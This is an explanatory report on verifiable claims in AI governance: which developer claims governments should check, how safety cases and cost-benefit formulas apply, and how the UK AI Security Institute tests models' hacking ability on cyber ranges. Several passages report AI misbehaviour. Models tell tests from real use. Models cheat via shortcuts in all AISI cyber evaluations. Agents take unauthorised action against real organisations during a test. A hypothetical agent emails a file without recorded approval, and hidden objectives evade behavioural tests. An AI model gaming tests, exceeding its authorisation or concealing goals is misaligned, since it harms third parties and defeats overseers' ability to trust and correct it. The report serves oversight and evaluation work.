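# Verifiable Claims in AI Governance: Which Facts Governments Need to Check, and How

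## What makes a claim about AI verifiable

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make many claims about their products and conduct, such as that a new model refuses to help with weapons or that outside experts tested it before release. Some of these claims affect whether a government permits, restricts or buys a system. A claim is verifiable if it is precise enough that evidence can count for or against it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, defines verification as the ability of one party to confirm or validate another's actions or claims. The party that makes the claim and has to support it, usually the developer, is called the prover. The verifier, who may be a regulator, an independent auditor or a rival state, checks the claim. Verifiers can err by passing a false claim (a miss) or flagging a true one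 (a false alarm).

### Models, compute and tests

Debate about such claims centres on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, describes today's leading models as neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In training, software runs vast numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so the model learns its behaviour instead of following rules that programmers wrote line by line. The first stage uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of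 specialised chips. Later stages refine the result. Using the finished model, for instance to plan a trip, is called inference. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run it.

Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips, chip-hours or single arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that a leading machine-learning conference should ask for better evidence. They use two legal thresholds to help define the frontier: 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶, ten times as much, in California's SB 53.

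Users usually interact with a system, which combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. Developers use safeguards to stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. Examples include training the model to refuse and adding a filter to the system that blocks harmful answers. The difference between model and system matters for any safety claim, because a filter in the system doesn't protect against someone who has taken the weights and runs the model without it.

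Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and usually a numerical score, so that people can compare models. Bengio and colleagues find a persistent "evaluation gap" in which results before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Evaluations can also understate a model's capabilities. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

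### Ethics principles and the 2020 definition

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published ethics principles. The principles were not binding, outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own, and critics spoke of "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) compared the situation with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology that surround an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. AI had no equivalent, and developers could help build one by making claims that others could check.

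Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the claims are to be true. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A developer's promise to follow its own published rules on data use is falsifiable, since a single log entry recording a forbidden use would show that the developer had broken it. Developers might also claim, in the group's list of examples, that they will act in line with society's interests. That promise is hardly falsifiable, because a company can defend almost any conduct as consistent with it. The definition treats verification as a matter of degree, since evidence makes a claim more or less likely to be true but rarely settles it.

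Formal verification is stricter because it requires a mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a stated requirement, given certain assumptions. Such proofs offer guarantees that testing usually cannot, but in 2020 the methods for machine-learning models were in their infancy. Proofs that a model would withstand manipulated inputs covered only a limited range of inputs, and exact proofs required too much computation for all but the smallest tasks. Even a proven claim can be misunderstood because of how it is worded. Differential privacy, for example, guarantees mathematically that, up to a set limit, nobody can learn whether a person's record was in a dataset. A layperson who hears that it keeps data private may think that nobody can learn anything new about her from the data.

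Commitments about AI are still difficult to verify, as they were in 2020. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which typically commit them to specific measures once their models reach stated thresholds. These frameworks are much more concrete than a code of ethics, but Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Second key update* that the commitments remain difficult to verify from outside.

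### Institutions, software and hardware

Brundage and colleagues sorted the means of supporting a claim into three families. One of these, institutional mechanisms, changes people's incentives or makes their conduct visible. Such mechanisms include independent audits and safety bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws in an AI system. Safety bounties were modeled on bug bounties in computer security, for which companies had already paid out many millions of dollars. A developer that claims its AI model has some safety property can offer a bounty to give outsiders a reason to try to refute the claim. If nobody collects the bounty, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because the community of bounty hunters may be small and some flaws are hard to find even when there is a reward.

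Software mechanisms concern a particular AI system. One example is an audit trail, a traceable log of the steps in a system's design, training and operation, like an airliner's flight recorder. If the log is trustworthy, an investigator can use it to check what the system did before an accident, rather than relying largely on the developer's account.

Hardware mechanisms depend on the properties of the chips. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where a program can run out of reach of the rest of the machine, even if an intruder controls everything else. It can support a claim that private data stay private while a program processes them. In 2020 enclaves existed on general-purpose hardware but not on chips specialised for AI, and they slowed the work slightly. In one test that Brundage and colleagues cite, training a small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes per pass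 through the data inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, with final accuracy of 90.8% inside and 92.4% outside. Some AI chips now offer similar protection. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which lets agreed code run on private data without exposing the data. However, researchers have broken enclaves before, so even this kind of guarantee depends on assumptions about the design.

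### Claims, arguments and evidence

A log, a bounty or a test result supports a claim only through some line of reasoning. Safety engineers write that reasoning down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Aviation, railways and offshore engineering also use safety cases.

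One common notation is called Claims–Arguments–Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The sentence "the model failed the hacking test, so it cannot help hackers" contains evidence and a claim but leaves out the argument, which is that no model that fails this test could help a hacker. A verifier should challenge that missing argument first. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observes that current safety testing relies on such implicit arguments. It proposes writing down each assumption as a "side-claim" and listing "defeaters", the known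 reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim.

In older industries, the prover could validate a fixed design and rely on that argument until the design changed. This is harder with AI. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that a company building on someone else's model may not be told when the owner updates it. A claim about an AI model therefore needs to state the version and date it applies to, because it can later become false.

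### Narrowing "our model is safe"

Goemans and colleagues applied the format to cyberattacks. At the time, developers argued that their models were safe largely because of what the models could not do. The template shows how to make a broad claim testable. The table applies its steps to an imaginary model, with made-up numbers in the last row.

| Claim | What the step drops or assumes |
|---|---|
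| "Our model is safe." | Nothing yet, but no single observation could settle it. |
| "The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk when customers use it through our servers." | Drops biological, chemical and nuclear risks, loss of human control, and the theft or release of the weights. |
| "It poses no unacceptable risk through known kinds of cyberattack." | Drops new kinds of attack, which the developer can only watch for after release. |
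| "It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure." | Drops skilled attackers, other methods such as phishing, other targets, and a larger number of attacks at the same level of skill. |
| "It scores no higher than apprentices on a set of exercises in finding flaws." | Drops the exploiting of flaws, which needs its own exercises. Assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. |
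| "Version 2.1, with a web browser and coding tools, solves on average no more than 12 of 40 exercises drawn from Cybench over ten runs." | Drops other versions, tools and prompts. Assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability. |

The upper steps are decompositions, in which the prover splits a broad claim into parts and deals with them one at a time, assuming that the parts together cover the whole. The last steps are substitutions, in which something measurable stands in for the thing people care about. Cybench is an existing collection of "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the participant must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scoring is easy because the participant either finds the string or does not. If the imaginary model solved an average of 15 exercises under the stated conditions, the prover and verifier would have to agree that the final claim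 was false.

Reducing a broad safety claim to specific tests involves some serious losses. Calling a risk "unacceptable" requires a judgement about how much risk to tolerate for the sake of the benefits. Tests cannot supply that judgement, and Goemans and colleagues leave it to others. They also advise developers to test the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is weaker for AI than for a human student, because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, a pattern Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" capabilities. The pass mark is also uncertain. Somebody has to test apprentices to establish that they can manage 12 exercises, and volunteers in a study may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason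 to pick exercises the model does badly on.

An average above 12 refutes the last claim in the table and removes this argument for safety, though the system might still be safe because of its safeguards. An average of 12 or less supports the top claim only if every assumption in between holds and similar arguments succeed for all the risks that the prover set aside. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that later work attach probabilities. For example, if an argument has five independent steps that each hold with probability 0.9, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

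A prover might prefer to stop at the bottom row, where the evidence is firm, but that would not amount to a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the case to concern an outcome, "the system is safe enough". Proof that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests does not meet that requirement.

### Matching the claim to the test

Company announcements often give only a test score and a grand conclusion, without the steps that connect them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, suggests that policymakers in this position ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

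To answer the first question, they separate criteria from constructs. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, while a construct is an abstraction that people must infer, such as intelligence. High marks on a standardised mathematics test are reasonable evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but high marks on Olympiad problems are poor evidence that it is intelligent, because intelligence includes much that the problems do not test. In the table above, the average over 40 exercises is a criterion and "safe" is a construct.

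Their main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are hard enough that experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues take three claims that a developer might rest on a high score:

- The model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. The benchmark mostly supports this.
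- The model accurately answers graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, for example from medicine and engineering, and from questions without ready-made options.
- The model has a general ability to reason. The benchmark largely fails to support this.

To support the last claim, a developer would have to show that the test covers many types of reasoning, that its scores agree with those on other established tests of reasoning, and that success carries over to problems outside science, such as logic puzzles or philosophy. The developer could also compare the scores with results on real graduate examinations. The verdicts are the researchers' judgement and not a measurement, but the method is useful because it shows that the same score on a sound benchmark can support one claim and not another. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that, before AI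 enters critical fields such as healthcare, governments require developers to state which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them.

### Three limits

Brundage and colleagues did not think verifiable claims would be enough to make developers behave responsibly, for three reasons. One, which the table also illustrates, is that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but people mostly care about the general ones. Evidence from published documents is consistent with this. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the information sheets that accompany models) and 24 benchmark reports. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. These figures measure how well the documents support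 their claims, so an unsupported claim may still be true.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the same pattern as an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the gravest consequences are often the hardest for others to reproduce. They treat "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" as a description when it reports a benchmark result. Once a developer cites it to justify a release, they treat it as a claim that the model is safe enough, which needs more evidence. If a developer cannot show its evidence even in confidence, they think it should narrow the claim to match what it can show. Lawmakers have been moving in the opposite direction, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026). Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now presume evidence about deception and hidden objectives in models, while the usual tests observe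 only a model's outputs.

A second limit is that people may not check claims even when they can. Consumers who say they value privacy still choose products for convenience or brand loyalty, and Brundage and colleagues did not think consumers should bear the burden of demanding evidence. Experts cannot always check claims either. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure observable at the time, but Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied substantially on internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings. Vishwarupe and colleagues think reproducible evidence is possible in this field but remains optional and unstandardised.

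Finally, showing that a claim is false may change nothing. The people most harmed by AI often belong to marginalised communities that lack the political power to resist it, and refuting a claim does not give them that power. Brundage and colleagues therefore considered regulation necessary, both to make developers produce evidence for their important claims and to limit the use of AI where there is not yet a way to ensure that it is developed responsibly.

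## When a government should verify a claim

A government that makes developers produce evidence still has to decide which claims to check for itself. Mahule drew 412 claims from only 92 documents, and checking one can take specialist staff and access to confidential systems. Most claims do not need that effort. If a chatbot writes worse advertisements than its maker promised, customers will notice and stop paying. Governments most need to verify a few narrow facts that grave decisions depend on, such as whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether a rival state is hiding a data centre.

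*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly argues that not every AI tool needs to be checked by the private bodies that some proposed US state laws would set up for this purpose. It cites a survey whose respondents found these bodies useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight falls short. The paper also holds that a verifier should not decide on its own which risks deserve regulation, which leaves that choice to governments.

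### Five conditions

Verifying a claim is useful only if a decision depends on the result. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, argued in a 1961 article on nuclear test bans that a state may cheat even when detection is very likely, if it expects to discourage, get around or endure the response. Roberts (2001), who revisits the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, gives the later example of Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance because its violations hardly threatened them. A government should therefore decide how it will respond to a false claim before it starts checking.

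For a claim to need checking, a mistake about it must also be harmful or hard to undo. A tax office that buys a poor chatbot can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

A government needs to verify a claim only if the claimant has something to gain by misreporting. Developers can have this incentive without acting in bad faith, as *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) explains. They often trade safety against performance, for instance when longer testing delays a release. If a new technique makes models safer at every level of performance, competing developers may use up the gain by cutting safety elsewhere and pushing performance further. They could avoid this if each could be sure that the others were holding back too. A developer's admission that its model is dangerous needs less checking than its assurance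 that the model is safe, because the developer has less to gain from a false admission, although even an admission can serve as advertising.

Official checks add little where other people can and will check. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and check by machine in minutes. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts this with engineering, biotechnology and defence, where methods of checking lag behind. Outsiders sometimes discover a problem before the developer does. During a test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, a system running OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to the test. But Hugging Face could see the intrusion because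 it was the victim. A model that a developer uses only inside its own network may leave no trace outside until something goes wrong.

Finally, the fact must be defined precisely enough to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose AI agent, a model that acts through other software, summarises files and sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The agent then emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window, but the server that grants permissions has no record of an approval. Whether the firm's statement is false depends on whether a confirmation in a chat window counts as approval and which log is authoritative. The paper therefore recommends that a claim specify its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records.

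Even a precisely worded claim cannot be verified if the available tests cannot show whether it is true. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

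### What a check is worth

A short formula combines these conditions. Suppose that a government will accept a claim by default, and will impose a restriction only if a check flags the claim as false. Compared with no check at all, the check is worth on average:

v·d·L − (1 − v)·f·C − k

- v is the chance that the claim is false.
- d is the detection rate, the share of false claims that the check flags.
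- L is the loss from relying on a false claim.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that the check flags.
- C is the cost of a needless restriction.
- k is the cost of the check.

The product v·d·L is the loss that the check prevents, and (1 − v)·f·C is the harm it does by flagging true claims. L should include only losses that the government's response would prevent, so it is zero if no decision depends on the fact. A strong incentive to misreport raises v. Vague claims and poor tests lower d or raise f. If d and f are equal, an alarm gives no information about whether the claim is true.

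For illustration, let v = 0.05, d = 0.6, f = 0.02, C = 50 and k = 5, with costs and losses in millions of dollars. If relying on a false claim would cause a loss of 1,000, the check is worth 30 − 0.95 − 5, or about +24. If the loss would be only 10, the check is worth 0.3 − 0.95 − 5, or about −6. With these numbers, a check that misses four false claims in ten is still worth buying if the loss would be above the break-even point of just under 200.

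An alarm from this check does not prove that a claim is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 50 are false and the check flags 30 of them. It also flags 19 of the 950 true ones, so the chance that a flagged claim is false is 30 in 49, or about 61%. If the potential loss is 1,000, that is ample reason to act. If a second check with the same error rates and independent errors also flagged the claim, the chance would rise to about 98%. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar escalation when findings are ambiguous. A verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, and in extreme cases demand that computing clusters go offline during the inquiry. A pass on the first check is also weak evidence, because it lowers the chance that the claim is false only from 5% to about 2%.

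The calculation changes if the default is to restrict, for example if nobody may release a model until the government accepts the developer's safety claim. The benefit of a check is then that it lets true claims through, and the danger is that it lets false ones through as well:

(1 − v)·(1 − f)·C − v·(1 − d)·L − k

With L at 1,000, this comes to 46.55 − 20 − 5, or about +22. When L is above roughly 2,080, the result is negative because missed false claims do more harm than the restriction. With L at 10,000, the same check is good enough to justify imposing a restriction but not lifting one. It would be worth about +294 to a government that otherwise accepts the claim, but a government that already restricts should keep its restriction even after a pass. With L at 10, the formula gives about +41, but the government would do better by dropping the restriction and skipping the check.

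Both formulas treat v as fixed, but real claimants respond to the risk of exposure. Economists study this as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other whether to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in such games. A heavier penalty leads the inspector to check less often, while the rate of cheating settles at a level that depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. In the example with L at 1,000, a check is no longer worth its cost once only about 1% of claims are false. An inspector who decides case by case will therefore check less at that point, however heavy the penalty, and cheating can return. A government can avoid this by committing in advance to a rate of random checks. People are also less calculating than the theory assumes, and in laboratory experiments offenders respond to penalties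 more than it predicts.

The cost of checking can decide whether an agreement is possible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI development. The pause can last only while each country's gain from it is at least equal to the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could advance faster as time passed, and its rival would have to monitor it more closely. In Gan's illustrative scenario, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting.

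### Candidate facts

Six kinds of fact come closest to meeting the five conditions.

| Fact | Decision that depends on it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new model cannot give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | Whether to allow, delay or limit its release | The developer, which has the model and the test results |
| Safeguards stop a deployed model from giving such help | Whether to leave it in public use | The developer, and outsiders who probe the public service |
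| A developer follows its own safety and security rules | Whether to rely on its other reports or penalise it | The developer's managers, staff and internal records |
| The model in use is the model that passed the tests | Whether the test results still count | The company that runs the model |
| A data centre did only the work its owner declared | Whether a limit on training has held | The data centre's operator and engineers |
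| A state or company has no large hidden data centre | Whether to enter or stay in an agreement | Builders, suppliers of chips and power, intelligence agencies |

These claims do not meet the conditions equally well. Outsiders can attack a public model's safeguards without anyone's permission, so a government has less need to do all of that testing itself. The claim that a developer follows its own rules combines many claims, some of which are too vague to test until someone splits them up. The claim that there is no hidden data centre is precise enough, but no single party holds the evidence for it.

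Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different violations. If a developer made a false declaration about a known project, the researchers and engineers on that project might notice. A secret data centre would involve those people and many others, including construction crews, chip and energy suppliers, and maintenance, security, finance, procurement and legal staff. Larger violations therefore tend to have more potential witnesses, although a state may be able to keep them quiet.

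### The case for broader checks

One objection to this approach is that companies can pass a narrow check without meeting its purpose. Seth and Sankarapu cite the EU's AI Act, which requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard of accuracy for the interpretation. A company can technically comply by supplying a picture of which parts of the input most affected the answer, even though this does not show that anyone understands the model. Easy substitutes for the fact that matters are favoured because companies want to release products quickly, governments want their industries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run than deep ones. Once one law accepts a substitute, later laws are likely to copy it. Seth and Sankarapu present this as a likely tendency, since they have not proved that the pressures cause it.

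Suppose the full danger is a loss of 1,000, but a developer can satisfy the narrow rule while leaving nine-tenths of that danger in place. The check then protects against a loss of only 100, and its value under the formula falls from about +24 to about −3.

A narrow check can also be accurate and still mislead people about the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole an "abstraction error". An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs inside the company or at a customer's data centre. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, without changing the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when other software chains many of its actions together. A company may protect its public service well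 but leave the weights open to theft. At least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors judge the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making, and grade each audit on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. Taylor also wants testing to cover more of the development process. Most frontier AI testing happens at the end, whereas chip factories measure each wafer at every step of production, so engineers learn which step failed while they can still correct it. Taylor would place government evaluators alongside developers' teams and publish some of the tests, arguing that cryptographic standards earned trust because NIST, the US standards agency, developed them in the open. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train a model to pass a published test, whereas a good cipher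 stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

The hardest objection to narrow verification is that it presupposes somebody knows the right rule. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point to SB 1047, a California bill that lawmakers passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An inspector who verified that cost would have learned nothing about the model's danger. Baker and colleagues concede that even if a verifier can prove that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, or that it scores below a certain mark, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the risk.

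### What narrower rules gain and lose

The main reply is practical. Baker and colleagues break the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared models and outputs came about as claimed, that they have the required properties (such as an acceptable test result), that all the work of known data centres is accounted for, and that no large data centres are hidden. A general rule, such as "none of this country's large AI projects poses an unmanageable risk", requires all four. An appendix to their report shows how narrower rules need fewer:

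- **A cap on how much computing power a country or company may own.** The owner declares its clusters, and the verifier only has to look for hidden ones. It does not need to know what any of the chips are doing.
- **A duty to do something, such as running the model that customers paid for and not a cheaper one.** The verifier only has to confirm that the outputs came from the claimed model. Hidden data centres do not matter, because extra work elsewhere cannot break the rule.
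- **A ban on some kind of training.** The verifier can first establish how much computing power went to development and how much to other purposes, and then examine only the development work in detail. Cloud companies could help by classifying their customers' work, or some chips could be locked into small groups that are impractical for training. A ban on some kind of deployment works the same way in reverse.

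In the formula, a narrower rule lowers k and may raise d, because the verifier can concentrate on one task. But such rules can be blunt, as the appendix acknowledges. A cap on ownership applies equally to a cluster that designs medicines and one that designs weapons, so C may rise. It would also do nothing about a dangerous model that fits under the cap. The appendix shows that narrow rules are easier to verify, but not that they are the right rules.

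Abstraction errors are easier to address, because most of them arise when people stretch a finding beyond its scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself accepts that a favourable finding about one product is not false merely because another product is dangerous. The paper on verification organizations proposes tying each finding to a defined service or decision process and barring anyone from applying it to a developer or a family of models in general. That works well for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but less well for a frontier developer, whose most capable model may not yet be part of any service.

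A government can close some of these gaps by verifying additional narrow facts. Confirming that the deployed configuration matches the tested one addresses unannounced changes, and accounting for computing power can expose large internal projects that an auditor never heard about. But these checks only cover risks that somebody has already thought of, and the formula cannot be applied to a risk that nobody has listed. Governments therefore still need broad audits to discover which facts matter, even if they base a decision to block a release or leave a treaty on a narrower finding that both sides can test.

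### Building capacity before the need is certain

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, think it would be a mistake for a government to wait until it knows the right rule before preparing to regulate AI. Their strategy of "radical optionality" is to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending freely on the ability to regulate later. It assumes that AI might bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form its risks and benefits will take, that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers, so if it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may finish too late.

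They would first require companies to publish some information and to report more sensitive information to the government in confidence. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, which they estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government eventually abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. They would then add audits to check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. They also recommend protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security for model weights and more expert staff.

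Winter and Bullock argue that such spending is worthwhile even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. A programme with a 5% chance of working pays for itself on average if its benefit, when it works, is more than twenty times its cost. That is plausible for a testing team that prevents one disastrous release. But the same reasoning would support almost any cheap programme with a small chance of averting catastrophe, so a government cannot use it to choose which of them to fund. The argument also depends on the programmes doing no harm when they fail, which is why the strategy excludes measures that would seriously slow innovation.

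Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or will turn them against political opponents. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI developer Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They think skill in testing models is much harder to abuse, and rely on elected bodies to supervise the agencies that have it.

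Baker and colleagues are more cautious about verification itself, which they warn could expose trade secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller developers would be exempt. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips.

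## Checking whether a model has a dangerous capability

Governments now run their own tests of whether a new model could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST. Both can test hacking more realistically than other dangerous capabilities. A tester can build a computer network, let a model attack it and then rebuild it, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a biological weapon.

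### From threat to score

Testers first have to specify the threat, including who would do the harm and what the model would contribute. If the worry is an unskilled criminal with a chatbot, they need to measure how much the model helps a person. If the worry is a model that carries out attacks by itself, they have it attack a target without human help.

Testers then choose a task to stand in for the threat. For attacks on companies, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws that let an attacker move step by step from first access to full control. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

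Testers also need the developer to give them a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to attack a network scores the same as one that can't. A government that can only use the public service can't tell how much of a low score is due to refusal rather than lack of skill. Testers check separately whether the safeguards work.

Much of the work is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Testers give it suitable tools and instructions, several attempts, and a large budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model finished in three of ten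 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A bigger budget might have raised the score, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In a later round, Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A cyber range looks as easy to score as a capture-the-flag exercise, with partial credit based on the number of steps completed, but someone also has to read the record of what the model did. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer through a shortcut in the test software has not shown that it can attack a network.

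Testers must also contain the model. During one routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its test systems.

### Why failure proves little

A genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it can also result from a missing tool, a token limit, an unclear instruction or chance. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

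Statistics can deal with bad luck. Suppose that a model fails all n attempts and that the attempts are independent. The highest success rate p still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten failures, p is about 0.26, so the model might still succeed in a quarter of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A criminal who could run that model 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success, provided the failures did not alert anyone.

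The formula does not account for the other explanations. If the testers gave the model the wrong tools, a thousand more runs with those tools would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The claim that a model cannot do something therefore depends on how hard and how competently people tried to make it succeed, and a verifier has to judge that effort as well as the score.

### The Zero Energy result

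AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network with a route that its builders planted for attackers to find. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the testers did not know a way in.

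Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with three separate sections, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own directory of accounts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for signs of attack. The model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to obtain the hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research section, and so to control the Windows machines there.

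| Model (all from OpenAI) | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the same reasoning as above, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones only in April.

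Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

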